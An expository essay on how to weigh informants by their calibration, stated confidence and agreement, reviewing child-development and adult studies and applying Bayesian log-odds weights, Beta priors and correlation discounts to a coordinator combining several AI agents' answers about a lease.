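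Someone who doesn't know about a block guesses, and is right half the time.

Suppose the informant makes one report, and the listener then learns for certain that it was wrong. Before the report, the chance that she knew about the block was

$$0.98 \times 0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.04 = 0.942.$$

People who know the answer are rarely wrong, so her error lowers the probability that she knew, which was 0.942. The chance that she knew and misreported is 0.942 × 0.01 = 0.0094, and the chance that she didn't know and guessed wrong is 0.058 × 0.5 = 0.029. The probability that she knew, given the error, is therefore 0.0094/(0.0094 + 0.029), or about 0.244.

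Now the listener considers what she said about her confidence. If she has self-knowledge, the probability that she would have said "I know" is

$$0.244 \times 0.99 + 0.756 \times 0.01 = 0.249.$$

If she lacks self-knowledge, it is 0.5. So after a confident error, the probability that she has self-knowledge is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.249}{0.80 \times 0.249 + 0.20 \times 0.5} = 0.67.$$

If she said she was guessing, 0.751 replaces 0.249, and the result is 0.86. The listener started at 0.80 in both cases, so the guesser's wrong answer made the listener more confident that she knows her own limits.

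In the experiment, the informant was wrong about both blocks, since the one she recommended failed and the other worked. Counting both errors, the probability of self-knowledge falls to 21% if she was confident and rises to 93% if she was guessing. The guesser is less likely to be knowledgeable in general (8%, against 34% for the confident informant), because she has twice said that she doesn't know. But if each of them now claims to know about one more block, the guesser is the better one to believe, because she is right with probability 87% and the confident informant with probability 73%.

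These figures illustrate the reasoning but are poor estimates of how many people have self-knowledge, because Gelpí and colleagues found that a range of settings fitted about as well. In the model, people without self-knowledge are also as likely to be falsely modest as overconfident. This assumption is wrong for an agent like C if it says 99% every time. If people without self-knowledge always said "I know", a single confident error would lower the probability of self-knowledge from 0.80 to 0.50 instead of to 0.67.

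### Do children track calibration?

Gelpí and colleagues compared the full model with versions that left out general knowledge, self-knowledge or both, to see which parts were needed to predict people's choices. They scored each version on how well it predicted those choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. The table gives the best version's lead as a natural-log Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one model over another. On the scale they use, a lead above about 5 is decisive and one below 1.15 means little.

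| Participants | Best version | Its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, one informant (Experiment 1) | Full model | 18.55 over no self-knowledge |
| Adults, one informant (Experiment 2) | Full model | 23.42 over no self-knowledge |
| Three-year-olds, one informant (Experiment 3) | No self-knowledge | 3.26 over full model |
| Four-year-olds, one informant (earlier study) | No self-knowledge | 1.18 over full model |
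| Adults, two informants (Experiment 4) | Full model | 0.93 over no self-knowledge |
| Four-year-olds, two informants (Experiment 5) | Neither trait | At least 3.71 over every other version |

The second experiment's result is the most impressive, because Gelpí and colleagues kept the model's settings from the first experiment and used them to predict the choices of people the model had never been fitted to.

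The third experiment used a real machine with a hidden switch and tested 118 three-year-olds. With no demonstration, 85% of the children chose the informant's block. After seeing that block fail or do worse than the other, only 19% did. But when the informant returned with new blocks, 80% followed her again, and it made no clear difference whether she had first been sure or guessing. In a similar 2016 test by Bridgers and colleagues, four-year-olds did hold errors against an informant, but they didn't reliably penalise confident errors more than admitted guesses.

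The fourth and fifth experiments tested whether seeing the two kinds of informant side by side would help the children. Two informants recommended the same wrong block, one saying she knew and the other saying she was guessing. They then disagreed about two new blocks, each claiming to know. Among 101 adults, those who had heard one informant admit to guessing preferred her, while those who had heard two confident informants had no preference. The 49 four-year-olds who did this task split 55% to 45%, no better than chance.

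The last result is weaker than it looks. All versions of the model made similar predictions for this task, so the simplest one won partly because it had fewer settings. In a comparison group where two equally confident informants disagreed, 79% of the children sided with whichever informant spoke first, which suggests they were easily swayed by details such as speaking order.

Birch and colleagues report that in other experiments, with 662 children aged three to twelve, children do use a person's history of calibration. Gelpí and colleagues also cite work by Kushnir and Koenig in which four-year-olds were willing to learn from someone who had earlier professed ignorance, but not from someone who had been confidently wrong. The age at which the ability appears seems to depend on the task, though the adult result is much more consistent.

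### Confidence as a commitment

*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) suggests that confident speakers accept a penalty, usually a loss of reputation, if their message proves unreliable. This gives listeners a reason to believe confident messages, even though anyone can say "I'm certain", because speakers who aren't sure will avoid the risk.

In three experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender. They were more likely to follow the confident one, but when the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. Two experiments also included senders whom participants had followed for their competence. After bad advice, trust in a confident sender fell further than trust in a competent one. Vullioud and colleagues had predicted this, since only the confident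 sender had committed to the message. But the Gelpí model could also explain much of it without assuming that listeners punish senders, because a confident error is direct evidence that the speaker's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

The commitment view does make clear what happens when nobody discovers the errors. Suppose a speaker gains *b* by claiming certainty, because more people follow the advice, and loses *k* if a listener finds out that the claim was wrong. If the speaker is right with probability *p* and listeners discover an error with probability *d*, claiming certainty pays when

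$$b > (1 - p)\,d\,k, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{b}{dk}.$$

Suppose an agent loses ten times as much from a discovered error as it gains from claiming certainty. If listeners discover every error, the agent benefits on average from claiming certainty only when *p*, its probability of being right, is above 90%. If they discover one error in five, it benefits whenever *p* is above 50%, which on a yes-or-no question means whenever its answer is better than a coin toss. If they discover fewer than one in ten, it benefits at any *p*, so "I'm certain" gives listeners no information.

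Sah and colleagues tested what listeners do in these conditions. Their participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with help from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong five times in a row. When the 184 participants in the first study learned the true weight each time, they rated advisers much as Tenney and colleagues would predict. On a five-point credibility scale, wrong advisers scored 2.23 if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had not, while accurate advisers scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if not.

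Participants' behaviour did not quite match their ratings, though. How far they moved towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, but a wrong adviser's confidence made no reliable difference. Much of the evidence that confident errors backfire comes from credibility ratings, so it may overstate how much those errors change what people do.

In the second study, with 377 participants, some received no feedback on the adviser's accuracy. They moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way to an unconfident one's, whether or not the adviser was right. They rated a confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54, compared with 4.41 from participants who could see that the adviser was accurate, but they followed the advice just as closely.

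Other participants could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. They did so 22% of the time, and less often when their adviser was confident. Those with a confident adviser bought feedback an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 for those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore discourages the checks that would expose overconfidence. If the lawyers have time to review only a few of the agents' answers, they should either ignore how sure the agents were when choosing which to review, or review the confident answers more often.

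Discovering errors doesn't guarantee honest reports either. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that an expert who wants to seem well informed typically doesn't want to reveal everything truthfully, even when listeners will later compare the reports with the truth. Suppose nine leases in ten allow a free exit, and an adviser has weak evidence that this one doesn't. The lease still probably allows one, so an adviser who wants to be proved right will say that it does and withhold the evidence. The coordinator then can't combine that evidence with what it learns from other sources.

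Overconfident speakers may believe what they say. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, had people do a difficult mental task and then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. This half became more confident of their performance, even in private. In a summary of the published study, they add that higher confidence helped people persuade others. Plentiful, clear and immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, but people rarely get it. The lawyers' marks, for example, arrive after a month, which is too late to help much.

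Other people can also raise a speaker's confidence after the speaker has made a judgment. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a witness might hesitantly pick out a suspect and then hear from a police officer that the decision was clearly right. The witness is more confident the next time someone asks, and the jury sees only that later certainty. C's 99% would have the same defect if C had read A's and B's answers before stating it, so the coordinator should collect each agent's confidence before the agents see one another's reports.

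## Agreement and independence

A, B and C also agree with one another, and agreement is the last of the three cues. Consensus among informants can be strong evidence even when it isn't unanimous. But like C's confidence, it is much weaker evidence if the agents read each other's answers before giving their own.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much a majority adds. Suppose an odd number *n* of informants answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and they err independently. The majority is then right with probability

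$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* informants are right, and the sum covers every case in which more than half are right. If three informants are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such informants the figure is about 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that each informant is right more than half the time. If eleven informants are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 25% of the time, and adding more such informants makes the majority even less accurate. This could happen when informants read a lease whose main text grants a free exit and whose amendment, which most readers miss, takes it away.

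The other condition is independence. Once you know the true answer, learning that one informant got it wrong must not change the probability that another did. Copying is the most obvious way to break this condition. If ten of the eleven informants copy the first, the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as the first informant alone.

Agents that never communicate can also share errors. Suppose that in one case out of ten the amendments are missing from the shared folder and every agent gets the answer wrong. In the other nine cases the agents err independently. If each agent is still right 70% of the time across all ten cases, a majority of eleven is now right 88% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 90%.

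The 92% is an average over close and lopsided votes. If each informant is right with probability *p* and the odds start even, the odds in favour of the majority are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of its margin. When *p* is 70%, a majority of six to five is right 70% of the time, the same as a single informant, while a majority of eight to three is right almost 99% of the time.

The theorem also does not imply that a majority will be more accurate than the best individual. D's answer outweighs those of A, B and C together, even if all three reached theirs independently.

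### Majorities and dissenters

Children follow majorities from an early age. In *Going With the Flow* (Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, 2009), three- and four-year-olds watched a film of four women with three unfamiliar objects. When a voice said "Show me the modi", three women pointed to one object and the fourth to another. Three-year-olds chose the majority's object 67% of the time and four-year-olds 70%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

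Two of the majority then left. The remaining woman and the dissenter gave conflicting names for new objects, and children of both ages accepted the majority woman's name about 60% of the time, even though nobody had shown that the dissenter was wrong about anything. In a second experiment, two women pointed with one hand each and the dissenter pointed with both, so each object had two hands pointing at it. The children still preferred the majority's object, so they were not just counting hands.

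This distrust of the dissenter can be reasonable. When four independent informants who are each right 70% of the time split three to one on a yes-or-no question, the dissenter is wrong about 84% of the time. Words are also a special case, as Corriveau and colleagues acknowledge, because agreement among speakers helps fix what a word means, so if everyone else calls the object a modi, that is its name. But agreement among agents can't change what a lease says, and a coordinator that copied the children would trust D less in future because only D found the amendment.

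In *Four- to Six-Year-Old Children's Sensitivity to Reliability Versus Consensus*, Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015) tested whether children would believe a majority or a person with a good track record. Three women misnamed four familiar objects, calling a cup a sponge, for example, while a fourth named them correctly. Every child gave the right names, so they all knew the majority was wrong. The women then pointed to unfamiliar objects, and the three again disagreed with the fourth.

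Some children saw the women disagree about unfamiliar objects before the naming errors, and others did not. A comparison group saw the majority name the familiar objects correctly and the dissenter name them wrongly. The table shows the percentage of final choices that went to the majority's object and to the dissenter's. The remaining choices went to an object that nobody had pointed to.

| What the children saw first | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 |
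|---|---|---|---|
| The women disagreeing, then the majority making errors | 50 and 35 | 66 and 20 | 72 and 18 |
| Only the majority making errors | 58 and 22 | 52 and 21 | 31 and 58 |
| Only the majority being right | 60 and 18 | 78 and 13 | 88 and 5 |

Only six-year-olds preferred the accurate dissenter, and only when they hadn't first seen the majority agree. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the early agreement made the group seem reliable, and that its later errors did not fully undo that impression.

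Four-year-olds chose the majority's object about equally often whether the majority had been right or wrong. Yet in Pasquini's experiment, four-year-olds endorsed a woman who was always accurate over one who was inaccurate 88% of the time. The tasks differ, but having three inaccurate women instead of one seems to have kept the children from relying on track records. Bernard and colleagues think that four-year-olds may follow a group to fit in. They cite an experiment by Corriveau and Harris in which children sometimes deferred to a group about which of several strips was longest, but went back to their own judgement when they needed a strip long enough to cross a river.

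### Many sources and one source repeated

Adults can miscount independent sources even when they have no need to fit in. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read one positive and one negative article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

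If the articles only pass on what the experts think, the second group has no more evidence than the third, with one expert on each side. But the second group's ratings were 13 points higher than the third's, almost as large a rise as the 15 points produced by four separate experts. Participants in all the groups could pick the cited experts from a list much more often than chance, so forgetting who said what doesn't explain the result.

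Yousif and colleagues ran four more experiments with 240 new participants each. The table shows how many points each kind of consensus added, compared with reading one article on each side.

| Material | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with participants recalling the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
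| News articles, counting only participants who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Before reading anything, half of the participants in the fourth experiment said that separate sources are more believable, 16% said a shared source is, and 33% saw no difference. Even those who favoured separate sources gave a single repeated source a lot of credit.

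Yousif and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of consensus in any of the first four experiments, but participants may still have treated them differently. The six-point gap in the fourth experiment comes from only 79 people, too few to rule out that participants gave the repeated source somewhat less weight. In the third experiment, a gap became significant once Yousif and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, and it did so again when they repeated the experiment. Participants probably discounted the repeated source a little, but far less than they should have if the repetitions added no evidence.

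### When repetition adds evidence

The repetitions may have carried some information. Yousif and colleagues note that readers may expect journalists to evaluate an expert before citing one. If four journalists all chose the same expert, perhaps that expert is unusually good.

Bayes' rule gives the value of this vetting. Suppose a journalist who comes across a claim repeats it with probability *a* if it is true and *b* if it is false. Each repetition multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *a*/*b*. A journalist who repeats everything has *a* = *b*, so the repetition adds no evidence. One who repeats 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones multiplies the odds by 1.5.

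If an expert is right 70% of the time, and four journalists of the second kind independently vet and repeat the expert's claim, its probability rises to 92%. If four such experts made the claim separately, its probability would be 97%. So with fairly mild vetting, one source cited four times can be nearly as good as four sources.

This calculation assumes that the reader would also hear about journalists who looked at the claim and dropped it. If 40 journalists examined it and only 4 published it, the other 36 decisions not to publish are strong evidence against it. A reader who sees only the published articles can't tell whether 4 journalists examined the claim or 40 did.

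Yousif and colleagues used student essays to test the vetting defence, because students lack the expertise to verify economic claims. The effect hardly changed, but the researchers concede that students might still act as a filter, for instance by citing whichever source they found most persuasive.

The bear experiment gives the defence some support. A reporter who wasn't at the school can't check whether a bear was there, so repeating one student's sighting adds little evidence, and participants gave the repetition little weight. A second person can assess an economic argument, and participants gave a lot of weight to repetition of one. Yousif and colleagues instead conclude that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know for certain. The two stories differ both in whether a second person can assess the claim and in how hard it is to know for certain, so the experiment can't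 show which explanation is right. Neither explanation justifies the answers of participants who had themselves said that separate sources are more believable.

Kim and Spelke (2020) defend four-year-olds similarly in *Learning from multiple informants*. In their cartoons, two characters looked into a box. One whispered to her two friends, and then all three said that the box held, for example, a brush. The other character had no friends and said that it held a key. Although each answer rested on one observation, the 16 children who saw this version tended to side with the group. Another 16 children saw the first character say "brush" three times while her friends stayed silent. These children had no preference, so hearing the word more often didn't persuade them.

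Kim and Spelke argue that the friends couldn't vouch for the brush themselves, but by repeating the report of the character who saw it, they showed that they considered her an accurate and honest witness. In a second experiment, she announced while her friends were away that she would only pretend to know what was in the box. She didn't look, and her friends repeated her answer as before. The 16 children who saw this sided with the character who had looked.

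That result shows that four-year-olds reject a consensus when they know it has no basis. It is weaker evidence that they treat repetition as vetting, since a child could reject the group just because none of its members had looked. A more direct test would vary how well the friends know the witness and check whether children give the friends' agreement more weight when the friends know her well.

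### When the evidence is out of sight

Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, left little opportunity for vetting by giving every informant a simple piece of evidence. In their first experiment, one jar held five red balls for each yellow one, and another had the reverse ratio. An experimenter secretly chose one jar and drew balls from it. Informants looked into a cup at a ball that the child couldn't see and said which jar they thought it came from.

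A red ball is five times as likely to come from the mostly red jar as from the other jar. If two informants see separate red balls and a third sees a yellow one, the odds are 5 × 5 ÷ 5, or 5 to 1, in favour of the mostly red jar. If the first two see the same red ball, the odds are even, because the evidence is only one red ball and one yellow ball. When Whalen and colleagues gave adults this task in an earlier study, the adults followed the majority if its members had seen separate balls but showed no preference if they had seen the same one.

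Four- and five-year-olds made no such distinction. In the second experiment, with 192 children, the jars held toy fish and frogs and the majority had three members. Children sided with the majority about 72% of the time when a fourth informant dissented, but only about 45% of the time when the conflicting evidence was a toy they saw themselves. In both cases, it made no reliable difference whether the majority's members had seen three separate toys or the same one.

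The third experiment explains much of this. Gelpí and colleagues removed the informants and showed another 192 children the toys in clear cups. With three toys of one kind and one of the other, children chose the jar that matched the three about 81% of the time. With one of each, they split about evenly. They also gave no extra weight to a toy that the experimenter called theirs. So children of this age can weigh the evidence correctly when they see it, but they have trouble working out from a person's statement what that person probably saw, so they count the statements.

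Slightly older children do better. In *Says Who?* (2022), Aboody, Yousif, Sheskin and Keil told children conflicting stories about which way a hamster had run. According to Gelpí and colleagues, six-year-olds thought that a group relying on three original informants was more likely to be right than a group relying on one, but five-year-olds did not. Einav (2018) found that eight- and nine-year-olds preferred a group whose members had answered separately to one whose members had looked at each other's answers. Five-year-olds preferred the group that had looked, perhaps because they took copying as a sign that the first person knew the answer.

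Adults therefore allow for shared evidence when it is a ball in a cup or a bear at a school, but largely fail to when it is an expert's opinion in a news article. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) reviews how well people use majorities. Mercier and Morin argue that listeners should follow a majority more when it is larger, when its members are competent, benevolent and independent, and when its opinion conflicts less with what the listener already believes. They conclude that people use majorities well when the information comes in a natural form. But their evidence is mixed on some points, including independence, and people often trust a majority too little because they give their own opinion too much weight. An adult might therefore overrate four articles that cite one expert and still underrate forty independent experts who contradict a firm belief.

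### Four agents and one report

Suppose the coordinator now has a fifth agent, E, and that A, B, C and E all say the lease allows a free exit. All four cite the same two-page summary in the company's files. D has read the lease itself and says it doesn't allow one.

Preschoolers tend to prefer firsthand opinions to hearsay when each side has the same number of supporters. In the first experiment in *Can Children Balance Majority Size with Information Quality in Learning about Preferences?*, by Buchsbaum, Gelpí and colleagues, four dolls looked into two boxes and recommended one of them. A fifth doll also looked but recommended the other box, and three more dolls repeated its opinion from hearsay. The 22 children tended to choose the box whose four supporters had all looked. But when Buchsbaum and colleagues made the better-informed group the smaller one, children leaned towards the larger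 group, and did so more than adults or a model that counts only independent observations.

For the lease, assume that such summaries are right 80% of the time, that D is right 90% of the time, and that the odds start even. If the coordinator treats the four agents as independent sources with 80% reliability, their answers multiply the odds of a free exit by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. D's answer divides the odds by 9, which leaves them at about 28 to 1 in favour of a free exit. If the four agents merely passed on the summary, they count as one source and multiply the odds by 4 only once, so the odds are 9 to 4 against.

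Now suppose each of the four vetted the summary before citing it, and would cite 90% of correct summaries and 60% of wrong ones. If they vetted it independently, each citation multiplies the odds of yes by a further 1.5, and the answer changes to yes, at 2.25 to 1. But if they all run on the same language model and read the same two pages, they may all have made the same check. If their checks were identical, the vetting counts only once, and the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of no. Most real cases will fall between these two, and weighting them requires a formula for correlated informants.

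D could also be wrong, even though it read the lease. If a specialist solicitor wrote the summary, and such summaries are right 95% of the time while D reads leases correctly only 70% of the time, the odds favor the summary over D by about 8 to 1. The coordinator should therefore ask who wrote the summary and when, and whether the four agents compared it with the lease. If the summary is older than the amendment that D cites, four agents repeating it are no evidence of what the amendment did.

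## Turning the cues into weights

The lease calculations so far have multiplied odds and treated each agent's marks as its true reliability. A coordinator that answers questions like these every day needs a weight for each agent that it can store, update and add to the other agents' weights.

### The best weight for an independent vote

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A yes from an informant with reliability *p* multiplies the odds of a claim by *p*/(1 − *p*), so it adds

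$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the natural logarithm of the odds, and a no subtracts the same amount. If $x_i$ is 1 when informant *i* says yes and −1 when it says no, Bayes' rule becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid \text{votes})}{P(\neg H \mid \text{votes})} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} + \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

The coordinator should answer yes when this total is above zero, because the claim is then more likely to be true than false. This rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) derived it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* for groups whose members differ in ability. The rule assumes that the informants err independently and that yes and no are equally likely at the start, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The second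 assumption isn't essential, because unequal starting odds only add the first term on the right.

An informant's weight is 0 if it is right 50% of the time, 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Suppose an agent that is right 90% of the time disagrees with two agents that are each right 70% of the time. The two together multiply the odds in favor of their answer by (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4. The single agent multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 9, so it is right with probability 62%. If a third 70% agent joins the two, their multiplier rises to 12.7, and the group's answer is more likely to be right.

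If the coordinator takes the lawyers' marks at face value, D's weight is 2.20 and the weights of A, B and C add up to 1.22. The best rule is then to give D's answer every time, and the other three only affect how sure the coordinator should be. It would take six independent agents, each 60% accurate, to outvote D. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, the weighted vote is more accurate than the best agent alone only if that agent's weight is smaller than the sum of the others'.

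They also extend the weights to questions with *K* possible answers, where the formula becomes ln[(*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)]. An agent that is right 40% of the time on questions with four possible answers gets a positive weight, 0.69, because random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

### Estimating reliability from a track record

The coordinator has to estimate *p* from an agent's record. The raw percentage of right answers is a very poor estimate when the record is short. An agent with two right answers out of two would get a *p* of 100% and an infinite weight, so it would overrule any number of other agents.

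Perfect short records are common even among mediocre agents. If 100 agents are each right 70% of the time, about 49 of them will get their first two questions right, but each of those 49 will still have only a 70% chance of getting the third right. Luck contributes most to the best-looking short records, so the coordinator should adjust them towards the average, a correction statisticians call shrinkage.

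The Beta distribution does this automatically. It is a curve showing how plausible each value of *p* is, with two settings, *a* and *b*, that act like counts of right and wrong answers from before the record began. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After *k* right answers out of *m*, the probability that the next answer is right is

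$$\hat p = \frac{a+k}{a+b+m}.$$

With a uniform prior, a record of nine right and one wrong gives an estimate of 10/12, or 0.83, and two right and none wrong gives 3/4, or 0.75, so the longer record now counts for more despite its error. Berend and Kontorovich prove that if the prior is correct and the agents are independent, the best weight is the log-odds of this estimate, ln[(*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *m* − *k*)].

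They also simulated groups of five experts whose reliabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Weights from raw percentages needed about 60 marked answers per expert to overtake the much cruder rule of weighting each expert by its percentage minus 50. The Beta weights beat both at every record length, but the test was as favourable to them as possible, because their prior exactly matched how the simulation drew the experts' reliabilities.

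A real coordinator has to choose a prior, and its choice can change the answer. With a uniform prior, D's 18 out of 20 gives an estimated reliability of 19/22, or 86%, while A, B and C, with 12 out of 20 each, get 13/22, or 59%. If the agents are independent, the odds are 2.1 to 1 in favour of no. But suppose the company has used many agents on leases, and their reliabilities averaged 70% with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. A prior with *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 matches that experience, lowering D to 83% and raising the others to 63%. The odds are then 1.03 to 1 in favour of yes. Twenty marks per agent are too few to settle the question without an assumption about how much agents generally differ.

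Agents also change, for example when a developer replaces the underlying model. A forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, makes old evidence fade. Before recording each new result, the coordinator multiplies both of the agent's counts by λ:

$$\text{right} \leftarrow \lambda \cdot \text{right} + o, \qquad \text{wrong} \leftarrow \lambda \cdot \text{wrong} + (1-o),$$

where *o* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The counts can then never add up to more than 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. Once they get close to that limit, the raw accuracy follows the simple learning rule used to model how people track advisers, with a learning rate of 1 − λ.

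Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time for 100 questions and then drops to 50%. After 20 more questions, its estimated accuracy is still about 83% on average using the full record, but 54% using a record with λ = 0.9. However, the second record never holds more than ten answers' worth of evidence, so the estimate for an agent that stays at 90% keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the counts also fade with time, the estimate for an agent that the coordinator has stopped consulting drifts back towards the average. This gives a second chance to an agent that was unlucky with its first question.

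### What a stated 95% is worth

Before adding an agent's stated confidence to the sum, the coordinator should replace it with the agent's past accuracy at that confidence level. Suppose an agent says yes with 95% confidence but has been right only 60% of the time when it was that confident. At face value, its answer multiplies the odds of yes by 19, but given its record it should multiply them by only 1.5. If another agent with 80% reliability says no, which multiplies the odds of no by 4, the combined odds are 4.75 to 1 for yes with the stated confidence and 2.7 to 1 for no with the corrected one.

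The corrected figure takes the place of the agent's overall accuracy. Multiplying by both would count the same answers twice.

This can raise an agent's weight as well as lower it. Suppose C said 99% on ten of its last 20 answers and got nine of those right, then said 60% on the other ten and got three right. Its total would still be 12 out of 20, but the estimate for its 99% answers would be 10/12. With Beta estimates and independent agents, that change alone would turn the lease answer to yes, at 1.6 to 1. The coordinator therefore needs to store each answer's stated confidence along with whether the answer was right.

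Splitting a record by confidence level makes each part shorter. If an agent uses many levels, the coordinator can fit one smooth curve to all of them. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, describes a standard version, Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability *c* to *q* by

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = s\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + t,$$

and chooses *s* and *t* to fit the marked answers. For the agent whose 95% means 60%, with *t* at 0, *s* comes out at 0.14. A 99% from the same agent then means 65%, and a 70% means 53%. The curve uses all the data at once, but it assumes that the agent exaggerates in a regular way.

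### Discounting shared errors

Everything so far assumes that the agents err independently. The usual correction starts from the correlation ρ between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If *n* agents share the same error rate *e* and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the fraction that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr],$$

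as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding up the variances and covariances. Independent agents would have only the first factor. The group therefore has the same variance as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Ten agents correlated at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or 1.8. More agents hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

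To use this in a vote, the coordinator can divide the sum of the correlated agents' weights by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With three agents like A, each with an estimated reliability of 13/22, and ρ at 0.5, three agreeing votes multiply the odds by 1.74 instead of 3.0. Suppose the correlation arises because two of the agents both copy the third half the time, and all three err independently the rest of the time. The exact multiplier is then 1.67, so the shortcut is a good approximation in this case.

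The formula for the effective number of agents can also be well off, because it describes the variance of an average and doesn't directly measure how often a majority is right. Suppose eleven agents are each right 70% of the time. In the earlier example, where missing amendments made them all fail on one case in ten, the correlation was 0.26 and the majority was right 88% of the time. If instead three leases in ten are misleading, and each agent is right 35% of the time on those and 85% on the others, the correlation is almost the same, 0.25, but the majority is right only 74% of the time. The formula gives about three effective agents in both cases, and a majority of three independent agents, each right 70% of the time, would be right 78% of the time.

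In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language-model judges choose the better of two responses. They found an average error correlation of 0.21 and calculated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. They, too, warn that this figure doesn't predict the majority's accuracy or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse.

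The coordinator has to measure the correlation between agents' errors, using questions with known answers. Two excellent agents agree on most questions because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that mixing cases with different true answers makes accurate models look far more correlated than they are. Twenty marked answers give only a rough estimate of ρ, with a standard error of around 0.2, so the coordinator should pool data across pairs of similar agents where it can.

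Ignoring correlation makes the final probability too extreme even when the answer is right. Li gave 38 judges log-odds weights based on Beta estimates and tested them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers with one objectively correct answer in each pair. The weights raised accuracy from 70.4% for a plain majority to 73.9%, but the average log loss, which penalizes confident errors most, rose from 0.57 to 1.22. Keeping only the three judges with the best records gave 80.3% accuracy and a log loss of 0.50.

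One remedy is to recalibrate the combined probability, much as with a single agent's confidence. Li reports that the full panel then beats the selected judges, with a log loss of 0.016, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98%. That figure is hard to reconcile with a weighted vote that picked the wrong answer in a quarter of cases, so Li's advice to keep every judge needs better support.

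### The lease, with all three cues

The table shows how the coordinator can put the parts together, adding one correction at a time. Every row except the last starts from even odds. The table assumes that C said 99% every time, that A, B and C run on the same model and have errors correlated at 0.5, and that D's errors are independent of theirs.

| What the coordinator counts | Result |
|---|---|
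| One vote per agent | Yes, by 3 votes to 1 |
| Marks and C's 99%, both at face value | Yes, 25 to 1 |
| C's 99% replaced by its record | No, 2.7 to 1 |
| Beta estimates with a uniform prior | No, 2.1 to 1 |
| Discount for correlated errors | No, 3.6 to 1 |
| Three in four such leases allow a free exit | No, 1.2 to 1 |

Recalibrating C has the largest effect and is the only correction that changes the answer. The correlation discount makes the answer more robust. With the stronger prior, independent agents narrowly favoured yes, but the discount brings the odds back to 2.2 to 1 for no. Adding more agents like A would not change the result in the fifth row, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them can multiply the odds by at most 2.1, compared with 6.3 for D.

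Even 3.6 to 1 is a probability of only 78%, and whether the coordinator should act on it depends on how serious each kind of error would be. If wrongly promising a free exit costs the company five times as much as wrongly ruling one out, the coordinator should say yes only when the odds of yes are better than 5 to 1. Li and Hai (2026) measured the effect of adjusting for the seriousness of errors in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 28 language models that approved or rejected items in tasks such as fact checking and code review. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Setting the required number of approvals according to how serious each kind of error was, while treating errors as independent, cut the loss to 52.5. Modelling the correlation as well cut it to 50.8. A coordinator with limited time should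 therefore work out how serious each kind of error is before it refines its estimate of ρ.

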